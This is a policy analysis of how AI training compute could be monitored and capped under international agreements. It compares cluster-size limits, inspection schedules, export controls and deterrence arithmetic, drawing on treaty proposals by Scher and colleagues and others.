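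The limit also had to be high enough to spare hobbyists and low enough to be effective. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 10,000 chips relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They describe a limit of 16 chips as challenging to enforce but say it might still have to drop to 8.

A 16-chip limit fits the ban on new models better than the cap on further training. Under the same assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 73 days. Reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would take about two years to reach that total, but more efficient training could exceed the cap within a few months on unmonitored chips.

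An appendix to the draft sets out how monitoring would spread from the largest clusters to the smallest.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Monitoring due by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run started on the first day. Coverage measured by computing power would rise quickly because large clusters hold most of the chips, but most inspections would come later. The main text of the draft gives countries only 120 days to bring in every cluster above 16. The appendix allows two years, which seems more realistic.

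### Costs, consent and objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

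The inspectorate would also be large. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are large enough to hold 100 H100-equivalents. Many of them contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm this. The 16-chip limit would also apply to clusters in much smaller rooms. The number of sites is a good reason to move small clusters into fewer buildings, as the draft proposes.

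The agreement could not begin without the consent of rival states. The United States and China would initially run it together, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for another country's developers to catch up.

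These two governments could deliver most but not all of the coverage. Gomes cites Epoch AI data that put about three-quarters of GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, which leaves about a tenth for other countries. The data come from a partial sample, but if that share held for the whole stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, other countries would have five million. If somebody could pool them, they would be enough for about 150 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The draft would therefore bar sales of AI chips to countries that stayed out and allow sanctions, or stronger action, against a dangerous project. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

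Hardware might eventually reduce the need for trust, because no single government could tighten the rules on a FlexHEG chip. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) also suggest letting owners return at any time to a basic rule that limits only cluster size. But such chips would take years to develop and spread, and inspectors would have to do most of the checking until then.

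Scher and colleagues defend searching for old chips, which critics of the plan question because new chips will soon outnumber them. They argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and the earlier arithmetic on chip lifetimes supports this. They also reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse and each government would suspect the other of hiding chips.

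Their ban on much AI research is harder to accept. They defend it by pointing out that if compute needs fall threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor falls just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. This is a strong argument for restricting research if one shares their aim, but readers who doubt that governments can police research will take it as a reason to expect the whole regime to be temporary.

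A register of chips and researchers could also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That answer is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect, because everyone else would be accepting a certain harm from surveillance for a speculative benefit.

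Even if every chip is registered, near-total coverage would leave a state that withdrew with working data centres, because the draft lets monitored chips keep running existing models. One million H100s could complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three days. Scher and colleagues note that destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen this to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the benefits of existing AI. They rely instead on strong verification and other states' willingness to intervene. With only three days' warning, those states would need to have agreed on their response in advance.

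### The case for covering fewer actors

Targeted coverage achieves more per inspection. Monitoring one cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents guards against a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. If the same chips were split into groups of 16, inspectors would have to visit 6,250 sites, and each group alone could complete at most 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in that time. The extra visits would be worthwhile only if someone could link the groups or train for years.

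Domestic regulation can also start sooner, because a government can monitor large clusters on its own territory without a rival state's agreement. Ansari judges existing mechanisms sufficient for reporting and licensing under laws such as the EU AI Act, whereas enforcement between rival states needs mechanisms that are still in early research.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator who could reliably locate exported chips would have less reason to extend export bans to more countries, so manufacturers could keep selling there. They add that governments would need extremely high confidence before lifting existing bans. Verified reports could also reassure competing developers that nobody was breaking the rules, which would weaken one motive for racing.

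The savings depend on exempting most chips, which is safe only while those chips cannot be used for a dangerous training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors exempt a data centre after confirming the number and type of chips inside. It warns that improvements in distributed training could make exempt clusters useful in combination. Officials also should not exempt chips because they are sold for running models rather than training them, since current chips of that kind can still train models too well. Every exemption would need an expiry date, or at least regular review.

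### A target for each aim

The right target depends on whether a government wants to cap everyone, oversee known developers or deny large runs to a particular state. The table gives the largest holding of ungoverned chips compatible with each aim. All the figures except MIRI's limit assume a 90-day run in 8-bit arithmetic at 60% utilisation, the cautious end of the earlier range.

| Aim | Chips to cover | Tolerable ungoverned holding | Who must cooperate | How the target fails |
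|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap everyone at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | All large clusters worldwide, old and new | 108,000 H100-equivalents per actor | The US, China, chip-making countries and any other country able to host a large cluster | A state hides a site or withdraws |
| Cap everyone at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (MIRI) | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents per cluster | The same governments and nearly all small owners | Records miss small clusters, or training needs fall |
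| Oversee developers' runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Chips that any large owner or renter controls in participating countries | 10,800 H100-equivalents per owner or renter | Home governments, cloud companies and chip sellers | A developer escapes notice or moves abroad |
| Deny a state runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Exports, rented machines abroad, and the state's existing and home-made chips | 10,800 H100-equivalents for the whole state | Exporting and transit countries, cloud companies, and the state itself for chips at home | The state already has more than enough |

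A universal cap can be enforced only above the amount of compute that could go undetected at hidden sites. *Is a pause enforceable* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore uses the detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents as the limit for a pause as well. If concealment raises the detection limit to 100,000, a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the loosest in the treaty proposals, is still just enforceable against a 90-day run. But a state willing to train for a year could reach that cap with only about 27,000 H100-equivalents, so even this cap might not constrain a state that hid its chips well.

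Verifying MIRI's cap requires different evidence. Scher and colleagues list no use for satellite images or power monitoring for clusters of 16 chips, but they rate mandatory reporting, sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful for verification between states. A dishonest government would control its own reporting, so its rivals would have to rely on the other three.

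Any universal cap would also need a procedure for lowering it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest adjusting the cap when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. This would tie the cap to measured progress instead of an assumed yearly rate of improvement. This method depends on tests that Al Ramiah and colleagues consider too immature to use without a substantial safety margin.

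Oversight of developers sets no comparable limit on the total number of chips left ungoverned. Five million H100-equivalents could stay outside it if no owner or renter controlled more than 10,800 of them and nobody could pool them. A regulator who discovers a missing developer can add it to the register and demand its records. That is adequate when the purpose is to learn about new models early, but too late if the developer has already trained and released a dangerous model.

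### Denial when the state already has the chips

To deny chips to particular actors, officials need to check where an exported chip is, who uses it and for what. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares several ways of locating chips. Timed signals are relatively cheap but reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored, which is a serious gap if 600,000 H200s can wait in Hong Kong warehouses. Video inspections cost less than visits, but owners can stage them. IAPS suggests using timed signals as a first check and following up with video or a visit when something looks wrong.

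Even perfect checks on new exports can't stop a state that already holds a million H100-equivalents from doing a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The run would take 32,500 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the state's stock, for 90 days. If the state lost 17.5% of its chips every year, the highest rate consistent with the earlier breakdown figures, it would still have about 560,000 after three years.

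Export controls may still limit how well such a state keeps up. In the next table's scenario, the state starts with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, the earlier estimate for China in late 2026, and can no longer import or smuggle in chips, or rent them abroad. It makes a million H100-equivalents a year, none of its chips fail, and the world stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

| Years from late 2026 | State's stock | World stock | State's share | 90-day run on a tenth of its stock (FLOP) |
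|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 million | 50 million | 7% | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 1 | 4.5 million | 130 million | 3.5% | 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 2 | 5.5 million | 340 million | 1.6% | 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 3 | 6.5 million | 880 million | 0.7% | 2.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The state's share falls to about a tenth of its starting level, while the largest training run it could attempt almost doubles. It would have far less compute than its rivals for experiments, advancing the frontier and running many copies of a model. But it could still reach any capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, and better algorithms would make that easier every year. A government can reasonably defend export controls as a way to slow a rival, but it shouldn't promise that they will prevent a run of a fixed size.

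### Whether partial coverage is worth having

Some advocates of a global halt doubt that incomplete measures can work. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare hardware limits, chip tracking and legal rules to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. They are writing about kinds of measures rather than percentages of chips, but the two are connected because a hardware cap on 95% of chips can't restrain the owners of the other 5%, and without tracking nobody knows who those owners are. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly warn that inspectors who can't find hidden facilities will monitor only what owners choose to show them.

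They are right that higher coverage does little to constrain an actor with far more chips than it needs. If one state holds all the ungoverned chips, raising coverage from 80% to 95% reduces its stock from four million to one million, which makes a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP hardly any harder. Raising coverage to 99% doesn't prevent the run either.

Once the remainder approaches the size of the run, each further reduction makes the run take longer. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes nine days with 325,000 H100s, 90 days with 32,500, and about two and a half years with 3,250. If others have a 3% chance of discovering the project each month, the chance of discovery before the run ends rises from 1% to 9% and then to about 59%. Coverage therefore constrains such an actor gradually, rather than starting to work at a particular percentage.

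Partial coverage may also deter a violation that it could not physically stop. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A party that wants to keep its cheating secret will refrain if

**chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain**

The penalty has to be worth about 1.7 times the gain if the chance of detection is 60%, and more than five times the gain if it is 19%, the earlier illustrative figure for a well-protected hidden site. Small chances also add up over repeated attempts, because secrecy fails if inspectors catch even one. If they have an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, they have about a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20.

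Penalties are more likely to deter a company than a state in a military race. A company that loses its licence or cloud contracts usually loses more than one model was worth. A government might expect the finished model to give it decisive power, which would outweigh any available penalty, and having the model might protect it from punishment. To deter such a government, inspectors would have to find the project before training finished, while others could still stop it.

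The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for limiting a target to what can be reliably verified. It left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty when they discuss covering large clusters first and small ones later. They also warn that a staged approach could give states more opportunities to hide chips, so a government that starts with the largest sites should secure sales records for the smaller ones at the same time.

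Gomes suggests that partial controls could make matters worse, because restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smugglers, foreign providers and private machines, where nobody can audit them. As evidence he cites a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025, which had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. The case shows that some buyers evaded the controls, but it doesn't show that total oversight fell, since the same controls may have stopped many other purchases. Gomes prefers open models with safeguards in the chips that run them, but he also expects that subsidised access to monitored cloud computing would keep more users where auditors can see them. That would be a sensible offer to buyers with legitimate needs. He acknowledges that some determined evaders would remain, but investigators could concentrate on them.
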